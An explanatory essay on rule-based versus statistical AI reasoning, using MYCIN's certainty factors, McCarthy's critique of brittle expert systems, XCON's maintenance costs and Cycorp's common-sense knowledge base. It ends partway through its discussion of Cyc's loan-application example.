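# Symbolic and Statistical AI Reasoning: Are Rule-Based Systems Too Brittle?

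## What are symbolic and statistical reasoning, and what does brittle mean?

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) reasons with explicit statements, such as facts and if-then rules, that a person can read and edit. Statistical AI reasons with numbers learned from data, usually probabilities or the weights of a neural network. Symbolic AI dominated research from the mid-1950s until the 1990s. Its first commercial success was the expert system, a program that uses hand-written rules, collected from human experts, to reason about one narrow field. Many companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s but later lost interest in them, and the most common complaint was that they were brittle. Neural networks took over much of the field after about 2012, and today's language models are neural networks.

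Symbolic and statistical reasoning are less distinct than their names suggest, because symbolic programs can use numbers too. A medical example makes the difference easier to see.

### A rule and the engine that applies it

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. The project's own introduction, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine is the general procedure that draws conclusions from them. Because the two were separate, the builders could change a medical rule and run the program again at once without changing the rest of the code.

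Facts in MYCIN took the form of triples of an attribute, an object and a value. The triple (GRAMSTAIN ORGANISM GRAM-POSITIVE), for instance, records the result of the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. Rules took the form of production rules, which are if-then rules whose conclusion applies when their conditions match the stored facts. Here is one, slightly simplified, from Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, an account of MYCIN's workings by the researcher whose dissertation it was:

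- IF the organism is gram-positive,
- and it is round,
- and it grows in chains,
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

An engine can run such rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and adds whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. To identify an organism, for example, the engine collects every rule that concludes something about identity, including the streptococcus rule, and checks each rule's conditions in order. If no stored fact settles a condition, the engine treats it as a new question and looks for other rules that would answer it, or asks the physician. If the physician replies that the stain was negative, the first condition of the streptococcus rule fails, and the engine drops that rule without asking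 about chains.

The program first asked the physician for laboratory results, and used its rules to infer them only if the physician did not have them. But for matters that require judgement even from a clinician, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tried its rules first.

A whole consultation followed in this way from a single top rule. To recommend treatment, the program had to establish whether any organism required it. One rule was that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, and another was that an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule inferred the site of a culture, so the program prompted the physician for it. The physician could type WHY to see the chain of rules behind the question. The questions came in a somewhat arbitrary order, which annoyed physicians, and Shortliffe had to make the program ask a few basic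 ones first.

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The system could use a new rule as soon as someone filed it under the attribute the rule drew a conclusion about, so nobody had to fit the rules into a fixed decision tree. MYCIN's builders called this independence between rules modularity, and it was much of the attraction.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

Most medical rules have exceptions. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", which the program's builders represented with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves it, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against balances out.

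Now add an invented second rule, which gives streptococcus a certainty factor of 0.4 because the sample came from the throat. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them like this:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

If the first rule has a certainty of 0.4 and the second 0.7, the combined certainty is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82. The first rule falls 0.6 short of full certainty, and the second adds seven tenths of that 0.6. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total never exceeds 1.

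Doubt about a rule's conditions lowers confidence in its conclusion. The engine multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the lowest certainty factor among its conditions. If the physician was only 0.6 sure about the chains, the streptococcus rule would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the combined figure would fall from 0.82 to about 0.65. A condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less counted as unmet. The builders chose that cutoff from experience, to stop the program from following up weak evidence and asking needless questions.

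The 0.7 came mostly from a physician's judgement. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, some factors rested on published statistics, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. Most combined the probability of a conclusion with the harm of missing it. The rule for burned patients favoured *Pseudomonas* over other possible bacteria partly because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resistant to common antibiotics.

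MYCIN's choice of therapy often stayed the same even when these guesses were made much less precise. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded all of the program's certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1, five of the ten cases still produced the same organisms and the same therapy. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the therapy stayed the same in seven. Some of this stability probably comes from the medicine rather than the program, since one drug covers many organisms.

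### A similar case in probabilities

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, requires something that MYCIN's formula leaves out: the prior, meaning the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Say that one culture in ten contains streptococcus, so the prior is 0.1. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Take ratios of 8 and 3 (these numbers are invented as well). The rule is simplest in odds:

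posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio

A probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 8 × 3, or about 2.67 to 1. The posterior probability is therefore about 0.73.

The same calculation can be done with counts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cultures, 100 contain streptococcus and 900 do not. The first sign appears in 80% of the streptococcus cultures and 10% of the others, and the second appears in 60% and 20%, respectively. Both signs appear in 48 of the 100 streptococcus cultures and 18 of the 900 others. Streptococcus is therefore present in 48 of the 66 cultures with both signs, which again gives a probability of 0.73.

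Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signs are independent of each other, both among the streptococcus cultures and among the rest. Certainty factors have the same requirement, although it is less obvious. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands. The three reports are strong evidence if the reporters worked separately and much weaker evidence if they all copied one source, but MYCIN's formula gives the same total in both cases.

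Heckerman also worked out what a certainty factor is in probabilistic terms. It measures a change in belief and not a level of belief. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had offered a definition along these lines, but Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that it made the answer depend on the order of the evidence. Start from a probability of 0.4, and add one supporting item of 0.7 and one contrary item of 0.5. The result is 0.41 if the supporting item comes first and 0.76 if it comes second. A different reading repairs this. For supporting evidence with likelihood ratio λ, set

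CF = (λ − 1)/λ

and MYCIN's combining formula follows exactly from Bayes' rule. Factors of 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to ratios of about 1.67 and 3.33. Their product is about 5.56, which converts back to 0.82.

On this reading, the probability implied by a certainty factor of 0.82 depends on the prior. If the prior is 0.1, the two MYCIN rules together raise the probability of streptococcus to only about 0.38, and if it is 0.5, to about 0.85. A user who took the certainty factor for a probability could badly overestimate the chance of a rare organism.

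Modularity causes another problem, which Heckerman illustrates with a burglar alarm. The rule "if the alarm sounds, then there is a burglary", with a factor of 0.99, works well enough until someone adds a second rule that earthquakes set off the alarm. A radio report of an earthquake now raises belief that the alarm sounded, and the first rule then raises belief in a burglary. But the earthquake explains the alarm, so it should make a burglary less likely. Adding a third rule that counts earthquakes against burglaries gives the wrong answer whenever nobody has reported an alarm. Getting every case right with rules of this kind would require a separate rule for each combination of observations.

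Purely logical rules do not have this problem. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, regardless of how we know they are parallel or what else we know. With uncertain rules, the conclusion can depend on both. Heckerman and Shortliffe therefore recommend belief networks in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. These are graphs that record which propositions bear directly on which others, and they follow probability theory throughout. Shortliffe, MYCIN's author, had thus come to favor the statistical approach to handling uncertainty.

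### From counted cases to language models

The numbers in the streptococcus calculation could come from counts of cultures and signs in hospital records. Where records are sparse, an expert can estimate them. Heckerman notes that physicians find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. The first is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the second depends on how common that disease and the alternatives are. MYCIN's rules required the harder judgment, from symptom to disease. However, a prior counted at one hospital may not fit another. If streptococcus turned up in one culture in a hundred instead of one in ten, the same two signs would give a probability of about 0.2.

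In this small example, a person still decides which signs to count. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, does not need anyone to make that choice. During training, a program compares the probabilities the network assigns to possible next words with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes a rule about streptococci or chooses a likelihood ratio for chains. Whatever the network learns about bacteria is spread across a great many weights that it also uses for cooking and contract law. Such a model need not apply Bayes' rule to a list of named diseases. Its numbers come from data, as in the worked example, but it lacks the kind of rule in MYCIN that a physician could read, dispute and correct.

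A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A solver is a program that decides formal problems by search or proof. Examples include theorem provers and planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines a learned neural part with an explicit symbolic part. In one common arrangement, a language model translates a question from English into formal statements, a step known as formalisation, and a solver works out the answer.

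### What brittle means

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, gave the complaint its standard wording. McCarthy (1984) wrote in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE* that expert systems are brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the uses their designers first had in mind and "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

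McCarthy traced the fault to what the programs leave out. MYCIN's rules ranged over bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but did not mention doctors, hospitals, illness or death. They could not range over patients either, so the program never compared one patient's infection with another's and would have been hard to modify to learn from experience. The form of the rules was also a limitation, because a production rule holds a fact only as a step in one particular procedure. In McCarthy's example, a person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked.

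Since 1984 people have used "brittle" more loosely, and it now covers at least four kinds of failure. They need separating because a system can have one without another, and fixing one may not fix the others.

*Narrow scope* means that the program cannot handle a case outside the field its designers had in mind. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after the Stanford group had finished MYCIN. A physician who entered a new bacterium like this one got the reply "unrecognized response", which was inconvenient but at least made the failure clear.

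With *blindness to one's own limits*, the program returns a wrong or incomplete answer that looks like any other, so nobody notices the failure. In McCarthy's example, MYCIN recommended an antibiotic for cholera and nothing else. Backward chaining helps explain such failures. The engine checks only the facts that its rules mention, so no other fact can change the conclusion, however much it matters to the patient.

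*Difficulty of extension* is a problem for the people who maintain the program. In 1976 Victor Yu was writing MYCIN's meningitis rules and gave many of them very small certainty factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, so that several together would carry a conclusion past the 0.2 cutoff. In an email reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the system, and called the system "somewhat fragile" in this respect. For example, four rules of 0.05 combine to about 0.19, and a fifth brings the total to about 0.23, so adding one very weak rule can push a conclusion past the cutoff.

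McCarthy's definition does not include the last sense, *sensitivity to small changes of input*, which critics of neural networks often have in mind. MYCIN had this problem too. In the early version, eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999. If a single contrary rule of 0.8 then applied, the program subtracted 0.8 from 0.999 and got 0.199, just under the cutoff, so one more observation changed the hypothesis from nearly certain to unknown. From about 1977 the group used a revised formula that divides the difference by one minus the smaller figure, which gives about 0.99 for the same evidence.

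## Why were expert systems called brittle?

Critics called some of the best expert systems brittle. MYCIN had done as well as specialists in a blinded test, and XCON, which checked customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, had become part of the company's manufacturing process. The critics mostly accepted these results, but they worried about how the programs behaved on cases nobody had planned for and how much work it took to plan for more of them.

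### Two programs that worked

A first trial of MYCIN's advice, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the study was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a stricter test on meningitis. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student all prescribed drugs from the same written case summaries. The treatment that the patients' own doctors had given made a tenth set of prescriptions.

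Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then wrote their own choice of drugs for each case and judged the ten prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. The treating doctors scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%.

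In all ten cases, the drugs MYCIN recommended also covered the organism that laboratories eventually identified. The drugs chosen by three faculty members and by the treating doctors did too, although the treating doctors achieved this partly by prescribing more. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings and the best faculty member received 50, on only ten cases, so it is safer to say that the program equalled the specialists than that it beat them. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four judges had chosen penicillin alone, as the program did, and the other four wanted a second drug as well.

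A test designed this way could not have exposed brittleness, because every patient had infectious meningitis and a person had already read the chart and picked out what mattered. MYCIN's normal use also relied on prior human judgement. According to the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program's opening instructions were written for a user who had "a patient who may have an infection". A physician had therefore already judged that infection was possible before the program asked its first question.

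XCON checked orders for VAX computers, added or replaced parts until each order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of the layout. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and customers often ordered parts that would not work together or left out parts they needed. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on the program, then called R1, in 1978. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, at least partly because they used conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of the program interacted and hard to add new knowledge. R1 used production rules instead. For example, one rule applies when the program is placing modules in a cabinet and has already picked the next module to try. It makes the program start checking whether there is panel space for a further part.

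By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million a year, while according to a University of Auckland account, Digital claimed about $40 million. Neither source explains how the figure was calculated. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that the program repaid its development cost every few months. Digital kept paying a large staff to maintain it, which suggests that the savings were real.

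### The cholera patient

McCarthy agreed that MYCIN performed about as well as experts when people used it as intended. It recognised the cholera bacterium, unlike the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, but in the cholera example it recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

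Cholera kills through fluid loss, which continues while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN had no terms for illness or death, so its rules could not compare how fast the treatment worked with how fast the disease progressed. *Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984), a later part of the same lecture, adds that the program made no prediction about what a treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered each drug's effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. A user could not ask what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient could go home.

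A rule that cholera patients need fluids would have been easy to add, but someone would have had to think of it, and then do the same for each other disease in which killing the bacteria is not enough. A general solution would have required a way to represent two processes going on at once, which McCarthy regarded as a major unsolved problem for the whole field.

In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled showing MYCIN to McCarthy, who typed in "Did the patient die?" The program could not answer. Feigenbaum, one of the leading promoters of expert systems, drew much the same lesson as McCarthy, that these programs got their power from detailed knowledge of a narrow field and lost that power at the field's edge.

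MYCIN never went into production use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be right to sell the program to doctors for their own computers, and got conflicting answers. Some thought it would be, provided that someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it had no way to detect cases beyond its limitations.

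### Rival explanations

McCarthy blamed the systems' lack of common sense. Others saw the same failures but blamed other causes, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

Bobrow and colleagues, who had built expert systems at Xerox, attributed the brittleness to shallow rules. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases in short chains, with no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a drug cures it. Such rules record what an expert concludes in ordinary cases but often leave out the conditions under which the conclusion no longer holds. Human experts also use these shortcuts most of the time, but they can go back to fundamentals when a case is strange. A few programs could do this too. One called Sophie worked out from first principles how a device should behave, compared that with the device's actual output, and suggested which parts might be broken. Such programs were too slow for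 large practical problems.

Bobrow and colleagues advised knowledge engineers, who interview experts and turn their answers into rules, to also establish where the rules stop applying. They advised companies to choose routine, bounded tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and to avoid any that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit".

Attaching warnings to rules is sensible for limits that people can foresee. A MYCIN rule could have carried a warning that it dealt only with killing bacteria, but whoever wrote the warning would first have had to think of a disease like cholera, and could then have written the missing rule instead.

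Computer scientist John Holland argued in 1986 that expert systems were brittle because people wrote their rules by hand and the programs could not learn better ones. His alternative, the learning classifier system, also used if-then rules, but generated them by trial and error. In Forrest and Mitchell's (2016) description, rules whose conditions fit the situation compete to post their results. If the outcome brings a reward, the rules responsible grow stronger and pass part of their gain back to the earlier rules that made the success possible. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, then recombines successful rules into new ones. Over time the system should build up general rules for common cases and more specific rules for exceptions.

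New rules would have little effect in familiar situations, where strong rules already win the competition, but they would matter when something unfamiliar came up. This is an attractive answer to the problem MYCIN's builders had, where one more weak rule could push a conclusion over the cutoff. Researchers applied classifier systems to poker, gas pipelines and models of the stock market, although other methods of learning from reward have since become more popular.

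Medicine is a harder case for Holland's approach, because a program that learns by trial and error could harm patients with its errors. McCarthy had a more basic reservation about learning. *Common Sense Reasoning* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned the best values for a set of numerical parameters. No setting of those parameters could produce the good play that depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation. A program can learn only what it has some way to represent. If MYCIN had adjusted its certainty factors after every cholera death, it would still have had no way to represent that the patient was losing fluid.

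The most sweeping objection came from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published *Mind over Machine* in 1986. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, they argued that computers follow rules, while people start by following rules and then move on to higher stages. On this view, an expert system would contain only a beginner's version of the skill, however many rules its builders added. The Dreyfuses accepted that computers could probably take over some functions that do consist of rules.

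Some of what the builders reported fits this account. Bobrow and colleagues found that watching experts solve problems worked better than asking them to describe their methods, and that most textbooks leave out the practical knowledge experts rely on. But the MYCIN results are hard to reconcile with the idea that rules can yield only a beginner's performance, since the program scored 65% and the student in that study scored 30%. The Dreyfuses may still have been right about how physicians think. A program can reach the same prescription as a physician through different reasoning, and the difference may show only when a case is unusual enough.

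Feigenbaum told the pioneers' meeting that in 1976 he and Penny Nii, a specialist in building expert systems, wrote rules for diagnosing lung disease from breathing tests. They worked through a pulmonologist's case files, asking how he or she had reached each diagnosis and adding rules. The program was still poor after 100 cases but good after 200. They stopped after about three weeks, with some 400 rules, because the pulmonologist thought there was little left to add. The pulmonologist asked "Is that all I know?" and took five years' leave to do something else. This is one participant's recollection four decades later, and the field was very narrow, but at least some expert judgement seems to fit into a few hundred rules.

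### The cost of keeping rules current

Builders of expert systems used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the slow and costly work of getting expertise out of people and into rules. The team behind a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers wrote more than 20 dense pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code. The best experts were usually the people their employers could least spare, and experts could also disagree. Schlumberger, an oil services company, built a program to interpret borehole measurements and discovered late in the project that the expert behind its first rules worked very differently from several others.

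Expert systems still needed work after they went into service. XCON, the best documented case, had about 750 rules in its first version in 1980. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, most members of the company's new maintenance group were engineers with no background in AI, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over the university's program, which had by then grown to around 1,000 rules. Digital later set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

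The program had 2,500 rules by the time of Polit's article, and Bobrow and colleagues put the number at about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work. They reported that roughly half of the added rules corrected or refined what the program already did. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% widened the task, for instance to the layout of cables and of equipment on the floor.

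Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules in XCON and reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well enough, but it was becoming steadily harder to change, and Digital had designed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

Brittleness may explain only part of this. Digital kept changing its computers, so any program that configured them would have needed constant revision, and the three conventional programs before XCON had coped even worse. But changes to XCON did become harder to make, which matches McCarthy's complaint that expert systems are hard to extend. Although the rules were written separately, a new one could interact with existing ones, so the maintainers sometimes had to redesign a whole set.

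Part of the difficulty was specific to production rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum et al., 1993) describes a later system for configuring telephone equipment at AT&T. Its knowledge base described the products instead of the steps for assembling an order. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack had to share, so the knowledge base limited the number of packs of the first kind to at most seven minus the number of the second. The program could apply that limit both when it built a configuration and when it checked one that a customer had drawn up.

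McCarthy had objected that a production rule holds a fact only as a step in one procedure. The AT&T design avoided this problem and could also detect many contradictions in the knowledge base automatically. But the products kept changing, some nearly as fast as Digital's and on a schedule the programmers did not control, and people still had to supply every new fact.

Sometimes a change in equipment made all of an expert system's knowledge useless. Researchers at Xerox spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a computer disk system whose repairs took up 30 to 50% of a repair group's resources. During a three-month break in the project, a new disk with a single, easily replaced circuit board came into use, and nobody needed the program any more.

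### A narrow tool with a sensible user

McCarthy also defended expert systems, arguing in the 1984 lecture that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense as long as the user has some and understands the program's limitations. For example, a physician would know that a cholera patient needs treatment for diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to give it. Asked afterwards whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, McCarthy said the answer was unclear and pointed out that chess programs managed without any.

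A member of the audience thought a consultation was safe only if at least two of its three parties (the program, the physician and the patient) had common sense. On that view, MYCIN is safe with a competent doctor and an alert patient, but becomes dangerous if the doctor starts to rely on it for things it was never meant to do.

The Xerox copier program followed this division of labour. Its builders assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so they made it an assistant. It kept track of constraints and alternatives, which people find tedious, and prompted the engineer for guidance when its own suggestions failed. The arrangement works less well when users know little about the subject, and those users would gain most from an expert's advice. Even then it can be acceptable if mistakes do little harm. Peter Hart told the pioneers' meeting about a diagnostic program at Ricoh, the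 office equipment company, that guided poorly paid helpdesk workers through faults in copiers. A wrong answer might have led to an unnecessary visit from a technician. The program used probabilities instead of rules, took one or two people a year or two to build, and stayed in use for ten years.

Rule-based programs also remained in ordinary use after the excitement had passed. Feigenbaum described TurboTax, the American tax-return program, as the most widely distributed expert system of its time, with millions of copies. Another participant, Paul Harmon, thought it was probably full of flaws, and neither knew for certain what was inside the current version. Tax suits hand-written rules because legislators have already written down most of the relevant knowledge, and the forms determine which questions can arise. Someone has to revise the rules when the law changes, but the changes are published.

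Product configurators followed a similar path. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes a configurator as a software engine that a company loads with its own product rules to check each order for missing or incompatible parts. XCON had done the same job, and by the late 1990s a company could buy a configurator as one component of a general business system. The lung-disease rules also lasted. In 1996 Feigenbaum, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, had trouble breathing and went to a clinic in the Pentagon. The testing machine there printed a diagnosis in wording he recognised from the program of 20 years before.

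### Why the companies failed

If rule-based programs were still useful, something besides brittleness must have hurt the companies that sold them. Phillips interviewed more than 20 people from the industry and listed causes that included founders with academic habits and little business experience, confusion over whether the companies were selling products or consulting, poor choices of hardware and programming language, and a failure to restrain expectations. Phillips did not list brittleness as a cause.

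The choice of programming language did particular damage. Most of the leading companies wrote their software in Lisp, which AI laboratories favoured but corporate computer departments hardly used. An expert system is most useful when it can read a company's existing databases, and connecting the two took Lisp programmers, who were scarce and expensive. Phillips concludes that customers put very few 1980s expert systems into service. Many of the programs also ran best on special Lisp computers. Fritz Kunze, who founded a Lisp company, remembered these selling for $100,000 each. Cheaper general-purpose machines caught up with them, and companies that had moved early to personal computers did better.

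Overselling made the disappointment worse. Forecasts published in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenues, in Phillips's rough figures, averaged around $400 million. Digital nearly cancelled even XCON three times, because the name "expert system" led people to expect an expert from the first day, and the prototype kept making mistakes. DARPA, the American defence research agency and an important customer of the industry, also began cutting its AI spending in the late 1980s.

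One item on the list overlaps with the critics' complaint. The companies had hoped to sell software as a finished product, but many sold an empty shell, an inference engine that the customer had to fill with knowledge. Most customers could not do this without help, so the sellers became consultants, and a consulting firm can grow only by hiring more people. The Carnegie Group, founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, earned 90% of its revenue from custom work in 1986 and still earned 70% that way in 1990. As of 1989, it had never made a profit. This reliance on custom work reflected the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since each new customer brought a new field and the rules written for the last one were of little use.

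Maintenance had a similar effect on customers. Bobrow and colleagues observed that some projects ended abruptly once the prototype's novelty had worn off and someone worked out what it would cost to develop and maintain. XCON was worth the expense because Digital configured computers in large numbers and lost money whenever an order was wrong. A program of equal size for a rarer or less valuable task would not have justified the staff.

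Phillips's evidence comes from founders, investors and journalists, who know more about pricing and hardware than about customers who stopped using a program because it gave foolish answers. The thesis may therefore undercount those customers. People in the industry also told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded, which biases the evidence the other way by making the technology's record look worse than it was.

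On this evidence, the difficulty of extending expert systems did much more commercial harm than failures like the cholera example. It made each system expensive to build and maintain, which limited the technology to narrow, high-value tasks. That market could have supported a modest industry, but the companies had promised a much larger one and relied on machines and a language that few customers wanted.

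## Can enough hand-written common sense cure brittleness?

McCarthy blamed brittleness on missing common sense. If he was right, writing that common sense down should cure the brittleness. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, began doing so in 1984 with a project called Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. About ten years later, Cyc moved to its own company, Cycorp, where Lenat was still working on it in 2023.

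### Falling back on general knowledge

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's definition of brittleness and suggested why people suffer from it less. When specialist knowledge fails, a person falls back on general knowledge, which is weaker but applies more widely. It includes facts found in an encyclopedia and facts too obvious to be in one, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. If general knowledge also fails, the person can reason by analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an invading army, which might suggest containing the infection as one would contain an enemy. Since knowledge of any subject could help in this way, Lenat wanted the CYC program to cover nearly everything.

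Expert systems had no broader knowledge to use when their rules failed, because their terms weren't connected to anything outside their field. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of a harmless-looking rule that if a doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. Inside the program, "asked in interview" is just a function that returns yes, no or unknown, much like a laboratory test. But patients lie about some things and misunderstand others, and the builders would have to add each exception when it caused a wrong diagnosis.

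With Cyc, the person entering the rule would first have to classify an interview question as a kind of querying. Cyc's knowledge base already classed querying as a kind of communication, which required that the listener understand the message and that the speaker want to convey it. Remembering required that the memory be accurate. Nobody had written this knowledge with medical interviews in mind, but the program could negate each condition to list ways the rule could fail. The patient might not have understood the question, might not want to give the true answer, or might have forgotten it, and the doctor might have misunderstood the reply.

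Hand-written common sense can handle exceptions that nobody foresees, such as cholera in MYCIN's case, but only if somebody has written the right general facts.

The plan was to take about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and encode their contents along with the knowledge their writers had assumed readers had. A larger staff would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. In 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would eventually fall to about one new concept for every ten articles, and said that it would be an interesting finding about common sense if it did not.

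### Assertions, contexts and reasoners

Cyc's staff write each piece of knowledge, called an assertion, in a formal language based on logic. They first used a simpler format, a table of properties for each concept, but it could not express sentences such as "every married person married someone" or statements about what Israel believes the U.S. wanted. The logic-based language can express both, and it also allows assertions about other assertions.

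Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. For example, you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, though a heart surgeon at work is an exception. The project at first gave every assertion a numerical certainty factor, as MYCIN had. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained that this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to rank one rule above another. Cyc instead gathers the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. One such rule is to choose the more specific argument. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque, then a Spaniard who lives there probably does too.

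A knowledge base of this size is bound to contain contradictions. Cyc handles these by dividing the knowledge base into contexts, called microtheories, each of which must be internally consistent but may contradict the others. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper by Kathy Panton and colleagues at Cycorp, gives the example of a father who tells a child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist. Both statements are true, the first in fiction and the second in the real world. Microtheories also reduce repetition. One that covers normal conditions on the Earth's surface can state its assumptions about temperature and pressure once, and then record that fluorine is a gas.

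The expressive language made reasoning very slow. A general theorem prover, which can work on any set of logical statements, has far too many possible steps to try. Cycorp therefore wrote specialised modules that each handle one kind of problem quickly. One answers questions like whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up the answer in a table filled in ahead of time, instead of tracing a chain of locations from city to state to country and onwards. Another balances chemical equations. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. The theorem prover remained as a last resort. When the staff noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, they switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

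This was a good engineering decision, but it weakens the idea of a general reasoner that takes over when the specialists fail. If no module suits a problem, Cyc may fail to reach a conclusion that follows from its own assertions. When a new application ran too slowly, the staff asked human experts what shortcuts they used and often wrote another module, so people had to hand-write methods of reasoning as well as facts.

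### Twenty years in the job at eighteen

The loan application is the standard example of what common sense could add. An expert system approves a car loan because the applicant has worked in the same job for 20 years, although the form also gives the applicant's age as 18. Panton and colleagues point out that the rules find nothing wrong, since long employment is a good sign and 18 is a permissible age. With a few general assertions, a program could reason roughly as follows:

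1. The applicant is 18, and so was born less than 19 years ago.
2. The applicant has held the job for 20 years, and so was working 20 years ago.
3. Nobody can work before being born.
4. The applicant therefore was working 20 years ago and also was not, which is impossible, so at least one entry on the form is wrong.

The program can't determine which entry is wrong. Panton and colleagues suggest that the applicant may have meant either two years or 20 months, and someone would have to ask the applicant.

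If the applicant were 22, the third assertion would not help, because the job would have begun at age two. The program would also need the assertion that small children don't have jobs. That is true only by default, since some babies appear in films, so the program could flag the form as implausible but couldn't rule it out.

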